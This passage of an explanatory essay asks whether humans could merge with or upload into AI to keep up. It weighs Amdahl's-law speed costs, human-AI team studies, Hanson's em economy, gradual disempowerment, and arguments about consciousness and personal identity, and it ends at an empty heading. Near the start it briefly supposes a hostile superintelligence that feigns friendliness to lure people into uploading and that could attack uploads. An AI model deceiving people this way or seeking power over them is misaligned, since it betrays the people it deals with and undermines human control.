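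By then, though, merging would be no defence against a hostile superintelligence. It would already exist before people could merge, and it would have no reason to help them become its rivals. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare enhanced humans to cyborg horses. Someone might eventually build one that could outrun a racing car, but not with the technology of 1908, when the Model T appeared. An implant that let a person control ten computers would not help much against an AI that could control a million. Uploading might make people easier to attack, since they would depend on computers to stay alive.

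If the superintelligence were friendly, people would not need to merge with machines to protect themselves from it. It could still offer uploading as a benefit, and Moravec's explorer might gladly accept. But he would have no good way to check the operation himself, and a hostile machine pretending to be friendly could make the same offer. He could safely accept only if someone had already worked out how to make AI trustworthy.

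A compromise would be to use AI that is good at neuroscience but not yet dangerous, and then halt AI development. A commenter on MIRI's update suggested that the last models before a pause could speed up research on uploading, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that carefully targeted AI might help with biological enhancement. If the pause were short, it would also help to train researchers beforehand. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than about 5,000 people work on anything close to brain emulation, even counting those in overlapping fields. This compromise is more realistic than waiting a century for neuroscientists to finish alone. But governments would have to stop AI development just as it was becoming most useful, and nobody knows how to tell in advance which model would be the last safe one.

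## Would a merged human keep up, or would the human part hold the machine back?

If the technology works and arrives in time, merged people would live alongside machines with no human part. Those machines might do everything a merged person could do, faster and more cheaply. The human part would then be a handicap, and people who had merged to keep up would fall behind anyway.

Moravec came to believe this himself. When he called humans a "parasitic drag" in 1978, he still thought uploads could compete, but in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) he was much less hopeful. He imagined AIs and uploaded people sharing a vast computer network, where all must earn their memory and processing time by selling their work. Those who earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others. An uploaded human there would be like someone "in a deep diving suit plodding along among a troupe of acrobatic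 dolphins".

Moravec thought uploads would need a simulated body to stay sane, because people in sensory deprivation tanks start to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He estimated that a brain would fit into 10¹⁵ bits, while a body and its surroundings might need a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI could do without the body, so it might need only about a thousandth as much memory. The upload would also waste processing time translating everything into familiar forms, such as displaying data as books and accounts as gold coins.

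Moravec expected uploads to economise by first giving up the simulated body and keeping only the details they noticed. They would then replace their mental processes, one at a time, with better ones bought from the AIs. The resulting mind might think wonderfully clearly, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

The storage figures are guesses, and simulating the body may be the easiest place to save resources, since video games already draw only what the player can see. But an upload that saved those resources would still think in a human way, and Moravec argues that this would also use too many.

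### How much a slow human part costs

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining part allows. If a fraction s of the work stays at its old speed and the rest runs k times faster, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

Take a job that needs 100 hours at human speed. Suppose that 5 per cent of it has to pass through an ordinary human brain and that a machine does the rest a thousand times faster:

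1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 20

The merged person finishes in a little over five hours, almost all of it spent on the human part. A machine working alone finishes in six minutes. A faster machine would hardly help the merged person, because the human part would still take five hours.

An upload can speed up the human part too. If that part runs h times faster, s in the formula becomes s ÷ h. The table shows the speed-up for different human shares when the machine part runs a thousand times faster.

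| Human share of the work | Ordinary brain | Upload at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 182 |
| 5 per cent | 20 | 690 |
| 1 per cent | 91 | 917 |
| 0.1 per cent | 500 | 991 |

An upload whose human part also ran a thousand times faster would match the machine's speed. Speed is therefore a much worse problem for someone with a brain implant than for an upload. But the upload's human part would still have to be as good and as cheap as any program that could replace it.

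People with implants could instead reduce the human share of the work. At 0.1 per cent, they would still be only half as fast as the machine and would have six minutes to spend on a 100-hour job. That might be enough time to approve the answer, but Moravec's explorer wanted to help find it.

Speed matters more for some decisions than for others. A commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, an online discussion, notes that automated share trading needs reactions in under 10 milliseconds, while a human takes about 250. Another commenter replies that people would gain little by deciding a hundred times faster whom to hire or marry. A slow human part could be worth keeping for decisions like these if it improved them.

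### Do people improve a strong machine's decisions?

Chess players have tested human-machine teams for longer than anyone else. The year after he lost to Deep Blue, Kasparov drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a computer. From 2005, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and programs, and two amateurs who were good with chess software won the first big one ahead of grandmasters. Admirers called such teams centaurs.

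It is less clear how much the people added. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan used a later chess program to grade 850 performances from these tournaments and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. The teams chose the program's preferred move more often than the computers did, and had 42 of the 50 best scores on that measure, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average.

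In a 2017 freestyle chess tournament, a computer playing alone came first, and the best team with a human in it came third. Correspondence players, who have days to think about each move and may consult programs, now rarely beat one another. According to an anonymous post in the forum thread *ELO rating*, the world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no wins. If that is right, the humans weren't making their computers' play worse, but none of them could add enough to win a game. ChessBase, which has an interest in the matter because it sells a database of these games, maintains in *Talking modern correspondence chess* that people and programs still work out openings together.

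Outside chess, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

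It mattered a great deal which member was stronger, as two tasks from one of the studies show:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81 per cent correct | 73 | 90 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 per cent correct | 73 | 69 |

Across all the experiments, when the human was stronger than the AI, the two together did 0.46 standard deviations better than the human alone. When the AI was stronger, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the machine. This is bad news for anyone who hopes to merge with a superintelligence, which would be better than the human at nearly everything.

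Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. It used AI agents to find and read the studies, and they extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. In those, teams did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, or 0.20 worse with outlying experiments excluded.

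The human authors checked just 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed. *AutoAnalysis* also included only peer-reviewed work, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used models that are now out of date. But newer models are stronger, and the earlier results suggest that this would make a human partner less useful.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2024 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74, and GPT-4 alone scored 92. Using GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by about two points, when it could have raised them by 18.

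*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows that if a person and an AI weighed all their evidence perfectly, the team would be at least as accurate as either alone, and more accurate than both unless the AI already had all the person's evidence. But people tend to count shared evidence twice, so when they and the AI agree for the same reason, they take the agreement as extra confirmation. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the AI alone did best, and a better rule for when to trust it raised the team's accuracy by only about 2.6 percentage points.

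A strong model can also perform worse with a partner. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), the most advanced models scored only 3.2 points lower in a calm team than alone, but lost another 25 points when a teammate caused problems. The tasks were designed to measure only the drawbacks of teamwork, so we can't tell from these figures whether a team is worth having.

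Teams in *AutoAnalysis* did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. A merged person could divide the work the same way, leaving the human part only what it did best. That may be quite a lot now, but it might be almost nothing beside a superintelligence. A faster connection might show people more of the AI's reasoning, but they would still have to judge when it was wrong.

### Hanson's economy of copied minds

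Human minds would compete well if nobody could build anything better. In his 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argued that computers might match the brain's power well before anyone knew how to program human-level intelligence. An uploaded mind would then be the best software available, even if it was clumsy.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes the economy that might follow. An employer could train one excellent engineer and make a million copies. Hanson expects typical ems (emulations) to think about a thousand times as fast as people, and the economy to double every month or so. Biological humans could not compete for jobs and would have to live on their investments.

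This is the best case for uploads as competitors, but few of the people who uploaded would benefit from it. According to the summary of Hanson's book in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), competition would fill the economy mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. Moravec's explorer would have to be one of those few, and most of his copies would exist to do a job. Hanson thinks the whole era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it, though an em running at typical speed would experience that as one or two thousand years.

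The larger difficulty is that AI now looks likely to come first. A weaker producer can still gain from trade with one that is better at everything, but it may not earn enough to live on. Suppose a dollar of computing buys a hundred hours of work from an AI but only one hour from an upload. Competition among AIs would push the price of that work down to about a cent an hour. The upload would then earn about one cent for every dollar it cost to run, and would need savings or someone else's support to cover the rest.

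### If the machine part does most of the thinking

Kurzweil answers the competition objection by predicting that the machine part of a merged person will grow until it does nearly all the thinking. In Amdahl's formula, this makes s, the share left to the brain, tiny. If machines multiply a person's intelligence a millionfold by 2045, as he expects, the living brain will contribute about a millionth of the total.

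It is hard to say what would remain human in a merged mind. The living brain might keep the important decisions, but then the machine part would have to wait for it. The brain also mostly couldn't understand what it was deciding, so it would tend to approve whatever the machine part proposed.

Alternatively, the machine part might take on the person's memories, loves and aims, and the living brain would hardly matter. This is more attractive, though the result may not be the same person. It amounts to gradual uploading followed by extensive enhancement, so it raises again Moravec's worry about how much of the original a mind could keep and still compete.

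Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that our drive to go beyond our limits is unmistakably human. But engineers could give the same drive to an AI that was never part of a person. If that drive is all that remains of the human after merging, a merged human is no more human than the machines it competes with.

Keeping some human aims might not cost very much. Suppose that invested resources double every year, and that a merged mind spends 0.5 per cent of its resources each year on friends and music and invests the rest, while its rivals invest everything. After a century, it would have

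0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent as much as a rival that started level with it. After a thousand years it would have less than 1 per cent as much, but it would still be unimaginably richer than when it started. It would lose influence without losing its life, as long as its rivals respected its property. Moravec's harsher conclusion holds if every mind has to earn its keep, or if the fast ones can take what the slow ones own.

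### Would anyone keep a slower human part?

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to doubt that slower minds could rely on their property and rights. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can do those jobs, companies that insist on close human oversight will lose business to companies that don't, and countries will face similar pressure from rivals. People could lose influence this way without any AI plotting against them. For a time they might be richer than ever while deciding less and less, rather like the citizens of a state that lives on oil money and doesn't need their taxes.

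*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. Past experience is also less gloomy in one respect, since pensioners generally keep their savings long after anyone needs their work. But pensioners can vote, and younger voters have a reason to protect them because they expect to be old one day. A superintelligent machine would not have that reason, since it would not expect to become human.

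The law could require a human part. If every company had to pass 5 per cent of its work through a person, none would lose to a domestic rival by obeying. But the rule would slow companies more as machines improved. When machines are ten times as fast as people, it would make a company about 30 per cent slower than it would be without a human. When they are a thousand times as fast, the company would be 98 per cent slower and far more tempted to cheat. Companies could easily cheat by having someone approve everything without reading it.

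For similar reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect compulsory oversight, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms to be mostly stopgaps. A country that adopted these measures on its own could fall behind others, so they would need international agreement. They also suggest developing AI delegates that could keep up with the competition while representing people's interests. A trustworthy delegate would give people much of the influence they might hope to get from merging, without surgery.

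Law protects the human part best where speed and skill are not the point. A vote counts once, however slowly the voter thinks.

Customers may also prefer a human even when a machine performs better. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated chess player, stopped defending his world title after 2021. According to TechSpot, he now promotes a version of chess that shuffles the starting position, which makes memorised computer analysis largely useless. Moravec allowed that a few uploads might similarly make a living from "human-flavored art".

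This preference helps unmerged people more than merged ones. A chess tournament would presumably turn away a player with an AI in her head. A defendant who wanted a human judge might not be satisfied with one whose thinking was 99 per cent machine.

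## Would the resulting mind be conscious, and would it be the same person?

Merging to keep up with machines would benefit the person who chose it only if the resulting mind were conscious and were still that person. An upload might talk and act exactly like the original but feel nothing, or it might have a rich inner life but be someone else. An IEET essay on a debate between Chalmers and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci notes that two people can both be conscious without being connected in any important way. Proving that uploads are conscious would therefore not show that anyone survives uploading.

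Philosophers usually call a being conscious if there is something it is like to be that being. There is probably something it is like to be a bat and nothing it is like to be a stone. Intelligence, by contrast, concerns what a system can do.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a silicon computer could be conscious. But nobody knows how a mass of living neurons could be either, so he sees no reason to favour one material over the other. He is a functionalist about consciousness in a broad sense: he thinks experience depends on how a system's parts work together, whatever their material. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defended this by assuming the opposite and looking for absurd results. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.)

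1. Suppose a robot has silicon chips instead of neurons. Its parts interact exactly as the parts of some person's brain do, but it feels nothing.
2. Surgeons could then turn the person into the robot in small steps, replacing each neuron with a chip that does the same job. The person would behave in the same way throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
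4. If it vanishes suddenly, a single neuron makes the difference between a full inner life and none. A surgeon could switch the patient's experience on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip.
5. If it fades, there must be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms while experiencing only a tepid pink. He complains about a noise he can barely hear. His reasoning works perfectly, but he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
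6. Neither result is believable, so the robot is probably conscious after all.

This leaves open whether the robot has the same experiences as the person, since it might see blue where the person sees red. Chalmers has a second argument against such a difference. If the experiences did differ and surgeons replaced the brain in ten steps, at least one step would have to change the colour by enough to notice. The surgeons could install the chips for that tenth of the brain beside the neurons and add a switch between the two. Flipping it would make the colour the person sees when looking at an apple change back and forth. But the brain would work the same way in both positions, so the person could not notice the change or say anything about it.

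Chalmers presents this as an argument about what is plausible, not a proof. Some people are badly wrong about their own experience, such as patients who have gone blind and deny it, but he replies that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

The argument's weakest point is its reliance on Joe's judgment of his own experience. At the start, nobody believes the robot when it says it is conscious. Joe says the same thing for the same functional reasons, yet readers are supposed to find it incredible that he could be wrong. Chalmers's evidence is that every rational, conscious being we know of judges its own experience fairly well. But all of those beings have brains made entirely of living cells, so they may not tell us much about someone who is half silicon.

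### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle has denied since 1980 that running a program is enough for a mind. In his best-known thought experiment, he imagines himself in a locked room with a rule book. People pass in notes written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies in Chinese. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, though he understands none of the language. He thinks a computer likewise follows rules without understanding.

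Searle later considered the silicon brain directly, imagining a patient whose doctors hold up something red. The patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his voice say that he sees a red object. Searle therefore accepts that experience could fade while behaviour stays the same, but he rejects step 5, because his patient knows what is happening.

Chalmers has a good answer to Searle, which is that the patient's brain is working exactly as it did before, so nothing in it could correspond to the new thought "I'm going blind" or to the wish to cry out. Searle would do better to say that the patient doesn't notice the blindness. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, compares such a patient to someone with Alzheimer's disease who relies on an electronic assistant for forgotten names. If the assistant were inside the skull and never failed, the patient might have no idea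 how much memory was gone.

Chalmers's own argument also has a consequence that many people will find hard to accept. Instead of chips, the surgeons could use tiny people, each doing one neuron's job. They could then gradually take over each other's work, leaving notes, until one person did everything. By the same reasoning, this whole system, which is more or less Searle's Chinese room, would still have experiences, though the person doing the work need not share them. Chalmers replies that it is just as odd for 100 billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do.

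### What integrated information theory implies

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts, acting together, affect one another in ways that the same parts acting separately would not. Tononi measures this with a number called Φ (phi). If signals pass through a system in only one direction, Φ is zero, however intelligent its output.

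The physical device itself has to have this structure, and software that describes it isn't enough. Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argued in 2015 that an ordinary digital computer would therefore not be conscious even if it simulated a human brain in full detail. Its transistors affect one another in a far simpler pattern than neurons do, whatever program they run.

On this theory, the result of gradual replacement depends on the engineering. If each chip sits where its neuron was and affects its neighbours in the same way, experience could continue, as Chalmers says. If the chips only relay signals by radio to a conventional computer that does the computation, Φ falls and so does consciousness, though the patient keeps talking normally. Tononi would have to say that Joe exists and is mistaken. This would undermine most uploading plans, though computers whose circuits physically resemble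 a brain might solve the problem.

The theory is controversial. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large, simple grid of logic gates could have a higher Φ than a person, and Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. More than a hundred researchers called the theory pseudoscience in a 2023 letter. It would be rash to assume that the theory is false, or to reject uploading because of it alone.

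### Seth's case for living brains

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness is a property of living systems, though perhaps not all of them. He leaves open the possibility of a conscious machine, but thinks it would have to be much more like an organism than today's computers.

Digital computers run algorithms, and Seth doubts that everything important in the brain is an algorithm. In an algorithm, only the order of the steps matters, while a brain may depend on exactly when things happen. Brains also have continuously varying electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells. Computers can usually only approximate these. Other biological functions need particular materials. For example, no program can digest food.

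Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, the page for a podcast interview with Seth, adds the example of neurons that interact with the body's metabolism, which a complete simulation of the brain would therefore have to include. If Seth is right, the problem begins at step 2, because a chip that passed on the right electrical signals would not do everything the neuron did.

Chalmers had considered this kind of objection. If silicon can't do a neuron's job, he wrote, then a silicon brain does not have the same organisation as a living one, and his principle doesn't apply to it. This reply defends the principle but doesn't show that an upload would be conscious. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, observes that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which only neurons and similar cells can have the organisation that consciousness needs. Someone could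 therefore accept every step of Chalmers's argument and still have an upload that isn't conscious.

Seth's critics think he is wrong to tie consciousness to life. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, replies that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply, argues that hybrids of evolved and engineered material make it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. These objections are reasonable, but they do less to show that an upload could be conscious, because a machine with drifting chemicals and its own metabolism would be an artificial organism, and few people imagine uploading into one.

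Much of this dispute is about whether consciousness is the kind of property that a simulation reproduces. Chalmers (2014) writes in *Mind Uploading* that a simulated rainstorm isn't wet, but a simulated computer is a computer. He thinks consciousness is like computing in this respect, while Seth suspects it is more like rain, in which case simulating a brain would not be enough to produce consciousness.

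### Why an experiment might not settle it

*Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) describes a "chip test", proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider, in which doctors would replace part of a patient's brain with a chip and see whether the patient reported losing some aspect of consciousness. If chips of one kind always caused such a loss, that would be good evidence that they were the wrong material for consciousness.

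The test could reveal a bad chip, but it couldn't confirm that a chip preserved experience, because a chip that exactly reproduced the neurons' effects would also reproduce the patient's reports, whether or not any experience went with them. Chalmers says much the same about his colour switch. He wrote that there is no point in doing the experiment, because everyone knows the patient will report that nothing changed.

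He does expect partial uploads to change people's minds. Once somebody's mother has had a few per cent of her brain replaced and is behaving normally, he thinks few people will seriously believe she is a zombie, the philosophers' word for a being that acts conscious but feels nothing. He is probably right about how people will react, but their reaction isn't evidence of whether she is conscious. Agar points out that Searle would expect uploads to insist sincerely that they were conscious.

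Agar also raises the possibility that an upload could lose consciousness by running too fast. The brain does many things very quickly and without awareness, such as keeping the body balanced, while conscious thought is comparatively slow. If experience cannot exist above some speed, an upload might be conscious at a human pace but not when sped up. Nobody knows whether there is such a limit, but it would matter because running faster is one of the main reasons to upload.

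### Agar's wager

Anyone offered uploading would probably have to decide before philosophers had settled these questions. Agar treats the decision as a bet on who is right: Kurzweil, who thinks that computers can be conscious, or Searle, who thinks that they can't. He assumes that uploading destroys the brain.

| | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep your brain | You live, with modest enhancements, but miss the larger ones | You live, with modest enhancements, and avoid death |
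| Upload | You live longer, free of disease and far more intelligent | You die, and a machine that feels nothing takes your place |

Agar argues that a reasonable person should keep their brain even if they are 80 per cent confident that Kurzweil is right. That would still leave a 20 per cent chance of death, and Agar thinks the potential benefits aren't large enough to justify the risk.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the prize. Let *S* be the value of the life someone would have by staying, *U* the value of a successful upload, and *p* the chance of success. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

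*p* × *U* > *S*, or *U* > *S* ÷ *p*

If *p* is 0.8, uploading is worthwhile only if *U* is more than 1.25 times *S*. So a 20 per cent risk of death doesn't rule out uploading for someone who expects a successful upload to be, say, twice as good as staying.

Agar answers that few people would find it twice as good. He compares a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million. Both are worth $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first, because a million dollars already buys most of what they want. Similarly, a long, healthy life with a somewhat better memory would satisfy most human desires, and people have few desires that only an electronic mind could satisfy. His argument is plausible for most people. Moravec's explorer is an exception, because he most wants to understand things that no living brain can.

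The value of staying biological matters just as much. Agar relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's prediction that medicine will one day extend people's lives by more than a year every year. Agar thinks this will happen before uploading becomes possible, so people who could upload would risk losing centuries of life. He concedes that if uploading comes first, it could be rational for someone with terminal cancer. A patient with one year left who could expect twenty good years as an upload should accept any chance of success above 5 per cent.

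Danger from superintelligence could have a similar effect, but only if uploads would be safer than everyone else. Suppose that remaining unchanged is worth 100, a successful upload is worth 120 and a failed one is worth nothing. With an 80 per cent chance of success, uploading is worth 96, slightly less than remaining unchanged. If unchanged humans also face a 50 per cent chance of ruin, remaining unchanged is worth only 50. Uploading is still worth 96 if uploads would escape the ruin, but only 48 if they would share it, which again makes it slightly worse than remaining unchanged. A hostile superintelligence could probably attack a computer at least as easily as a human body, so fear of such an attack is a poor reason to upload.

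Agar's argument also supports waiting better than it supports refusing. A person who stays biological can usually upload later, but uploading into a machine that feels nothing can't be undone. For someone in good health in a fairly safe world, the best time to upload may be near the end of their biological life.

However, Agar's table leaves out the possibility that an upload is conscious but is not you. He describes success as an upload that is both conscious and you, and failure as an upload that is not conscious. If an upload has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious, and a conscious upload has a 50 per cent chance of being the same person, then *p* is 0.4 and the uploaded life has to be worth two and a half times as much as staying.

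### What makes someone the same person?

Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself who has the same kind of experiences as he does. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would still be dead. Having the same organisation may be enough for the same kind of consciousness, but it can't make two beings one person.

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what is enough:

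- On Moravec's view, a person is a pattern and process, and survives wherever the process continues. Kurzweil similarly compares himself to "the pattern that water makes in a stream", which stays while the water flows past.
- On the psychological view, a person survives through overlapping chains of memory, character and intention, in which earlier states cause later ones. A perfect twin who appeared by coincidence would have the right pattern but not the right history.
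- On the bodily view, a person survives only as long as the same living brain or organism does.
- The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people worry about the wrong thing. What matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R. It usually goes together with being the same person, but it doesn't have to.

Kurzweil supports his view that a person is a pattern, like the one water makes in a stream, by claiming that even neurons replace all their molecules within a month. That is an exaggeration, because a neuron generally keeps its DNA for life. The pattern in a stream also persists through gradual change in one place, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that a person's pattern could stop in a brain and start again in a computer across the room.

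Turner and Schneider have a different objection to Moravec's view. They argue that a program, like an equation, does not exist at any place or time, whereas a person's thoughts happen at particular times and cause things. Moravec could answer that a person is a program running on some particular machine. But then a second machine running the same program would seem to be a second person, so an uploader should worry that the upload would be someone else.

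| View | Destructive uploading | Gradual uploading | A copy made while the original lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec's pattern | Survival | Survival | Both seem to be the same person |
| Psychological continuity | Survival, if a computer is an acceptable way to carry memories forward | Survival | Both have a claim, and the theory needs an extra rule to choose |
| Bodily continuity | Death | Death by the end, if not sooner | The original survives and the copy is someone new |
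| Parfit | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives in both |

All the entries for survival assume that the upload is conscious.

### The original who wakes up in the scanner

The last column causes the most trouble. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an extract from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, illustrates the problem with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to move his mind into an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life, but when a doctor tells him the scan is finished, he realises he is still the man with the tumour. The android gets his property, and he goes to a colony on the moon to die.

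On Moravec's view, both the android and the man on the moon are Jake. But one thing can't be identical to two different things. If Jake were both, the android would be the man on the moon, which is false, since one can die while the other lives. An article in Practical Ethics makes the same point about identical twins. About one early embryo in 200 splits in two, and neither twin can be the same thing as the embryo they came from, because then the twins would be the same as each other.

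Chalmers argues for a pessimistic view of destructive uploading. If the android isn't Jake when the man in the scanner survives, it is hard to see how killing that man could make it Jake. The company would do nothing different to the android, so whether the android was Jake would depend on what happened to somebody else.

Some philosophers accept that result because they think a person continues as whichever later being is most closely related to them. The man in the scanner is Jake's closest continuer as long as he exists, and otherwise the android is. This avoids the contradiction but has strange consequences. For example, a nurse who found the original Jake still breathing and saved him would take away the android's identity as Jake without touching it.

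Schneider would add the condition that a person must follow a continuous path through space and time. The man who walks out of the laboratory follows such a path, but the android does not, because it appears somewhere else. The condition gives the answer most people want in Jake's case, but it also means that nobody survives being uploaded by scanning.

Parfit replied with a thought experiment about dividing a brain. Some people have lived with only half a brain, so he assumed that a person would survive if surgeons moved one half to a new body and destroyed the other. If they instead moved each half to a different body, the original person couldn't be identical to both of the people who woke up. But it would be strange to call that death, since either half alone would have been enough for survival. Parfit concluded that each of the two people has what matters in survival, even though neither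 is strictly the same person as the original.

For Jake, this means the man on the moon should regard the android's future as about as good as his own survival. That is very hard for him to believe, because he will never see what the android sees and he is afraid of dying. Parfit knew this, and thought the fear rested on a false belief that there is some deep extra fact about who a person is. He found it liberating to give up that belief. Many careful readers of Parfit still can't give it up, and they may be right that Jake has lost something by ending up on the moon.

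### Does it help to go slowly?

Chalmers is unsure whether a person would survive destructive uploading. His instincts favour survival, but he says he would hesitate before trying it. He is fairly confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He imagines doctors replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain with electronics each month for 100 months. Dave is surely still Dave after the first month, and the same goes for each month after that. If he is the same person at every stage as at the one before, then the fully electronic Dave is the original Dave.

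The argument about identity uses the same operation as the argument about consciousness, but less convincingly, because it relies much more heavily on the steps being small. Such arguments can go wrong. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains will eventually have no heap. The argument about consciousness doesn't rely on small steps. Chalmers accepts that experience might fade by degrees, then gives a separate reason to doubt that it would, the bizarre condition of Joe.

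Survival could also come in degrees, so that Dave dies little by little as chips replace his brain cells. Chalmers objects that ordinary brains also lose cells and replace matter, and nobody thinks this is slowly killing us. The objection is fair, but the new matter in an ordinary brain becomes part of the same living cells, while the chips replace them. Someone who holds the bodily view can say that the chips therefore destroy the brain rather than maintain it.

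Chalmers's best argument rests on Dave's stream of consciousness. If Dave is awake during the operation, his experience at each moment continues directly into the next, so it is hard to say when one person's experience stopped and another's began. A single stream running through the whole operation is strong evidence of a single person, provided the upload is conscious.

If slow replacement works, faster replacement might too. Chalmers can't see why a process that Dave would survive over years should kill him over hours or minutes, or why an instant replacement should be so different from one that takes a few seconds. Someone who rejects destructive uploading has to say that the stages in between matter. People often say this about the ship of Theseus. They think it remains the same ship if its crew replace every plank over many years, but that a replica built in another harbour is a new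 ship.

The ship of Theseus also shows that gradual replacement doesn't completely remove the problem of copies. Thomas Hobbes imagined someone reassembling the old planks, so that two ships had a claim to be the original. Suppose Dave's surgeon kept every neuron and rebuilt the brain from them. The electronic Dave would have the unbroken stream of consciousness, while the rebuilt one would have all the original tissue and remember going in for surgery. Anyone certain that Dave survived as the electronic one has to explain why the rebuilt one is wrong to say he is Dave.

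### Could merging end a person without uploading?

Schneider thinks people should worry long before their whole brain is in a computer. Turner and Schneider describe an imaginary shop in 2045, the Center for Mind Design. One product gives customers a gift for mathematics, and another gives them the calm of a Zen master. A bundle called Merge, still in clinical trials, would gradually augment all of a customer's mental functions and move them to the cloud over five years.

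They see two ways in which a customer could die without anyone noticing:

- If a person is essentially a brain, each product that replaces living tissue removes part of the person. At some point too little remains, and the customer is gone even if the chips are conscious.
- If a person depends on psychological continuity, new tissue isn't the problem. But a product that changes memory and character drastically enough could break the chain, even if the brain stayed whole.

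The being who left the shop would remember buying Merge and would not know that anything had gone wrong. Schneider considers whether it is the same person harder to test than whether it is conscious, because every theory of identity predicts the same behaviour.

The best reply is that people already change enormously. A woman of 55 has few of the memories, beliefs or tastes she had at five, but hardly anyone thinks the five-year-old has died. Chalmers argues that if an enhancement replaces someone's way of thinking one component at a time, with reasonable continuity from each stage to the next, it is reasonable to say the person survives.

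Some invented numbers show how far this reply goes. Suppose someone keeps 90 per cent of their memories and traits from one year to the next. After fifty years they would have

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or half a per cent of what they started with. If Merge made an equally large change in five years, the customer would keep about 35 per cent from one year to the next, which sounds alarming. But from one month to the next they would keep about 92 per cent, and from one day to the next nearly everything. Parfit's test for a strong enough link was that at least half the usual connections should hold from one day to the next, and Merge would easily pass it. So if ordinary growth preserves a person because each step is small, a fast enhancement could do so too.

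The reply is therefore strong against the worry about broken chains, but it does not help with the worry about tissue, because a child who grows up keeps her brain. Parfit also thought that direct connections mattered as well as the chain, and that people could reasonably care less about a future self who had few of them. So someone who expects to share half a per cent of his present character with the final explorer might be dissatisfied even if the chain holds.

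Growing up and buying an enhancement also differ in who directs the change. Turner and Schneider discuss philosophers who think that a person needs a life story as well as a chain of memories, and that the person has to put the story together. People can usually do this as they grow up. A woman who gave up religion at thirty can say what persuaded her, while someone who bought an enhancement to become calmer might only be able to say that they bought it. If a device also wrote its owner's story, as some life-recording devices already partly do, it is unclear whether it would strengthen the person or take over.

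Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility". They would add devices to healthy brain tissue without replacing any of it, and use biological treatments to keep the brain alive. They also want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute over identity to customers, as clinics explain a drug's medical risks. This is sensible advice, and most of today's implants already leave healthy tissue in place. But it may not protect someone who uses Kurzweil's artificial neocortex, which could do almost all the thinking while leaving every neuron in place. Turner and Schneider admit that such an addition might also be too radical for the person to survive.

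### What philosophers say

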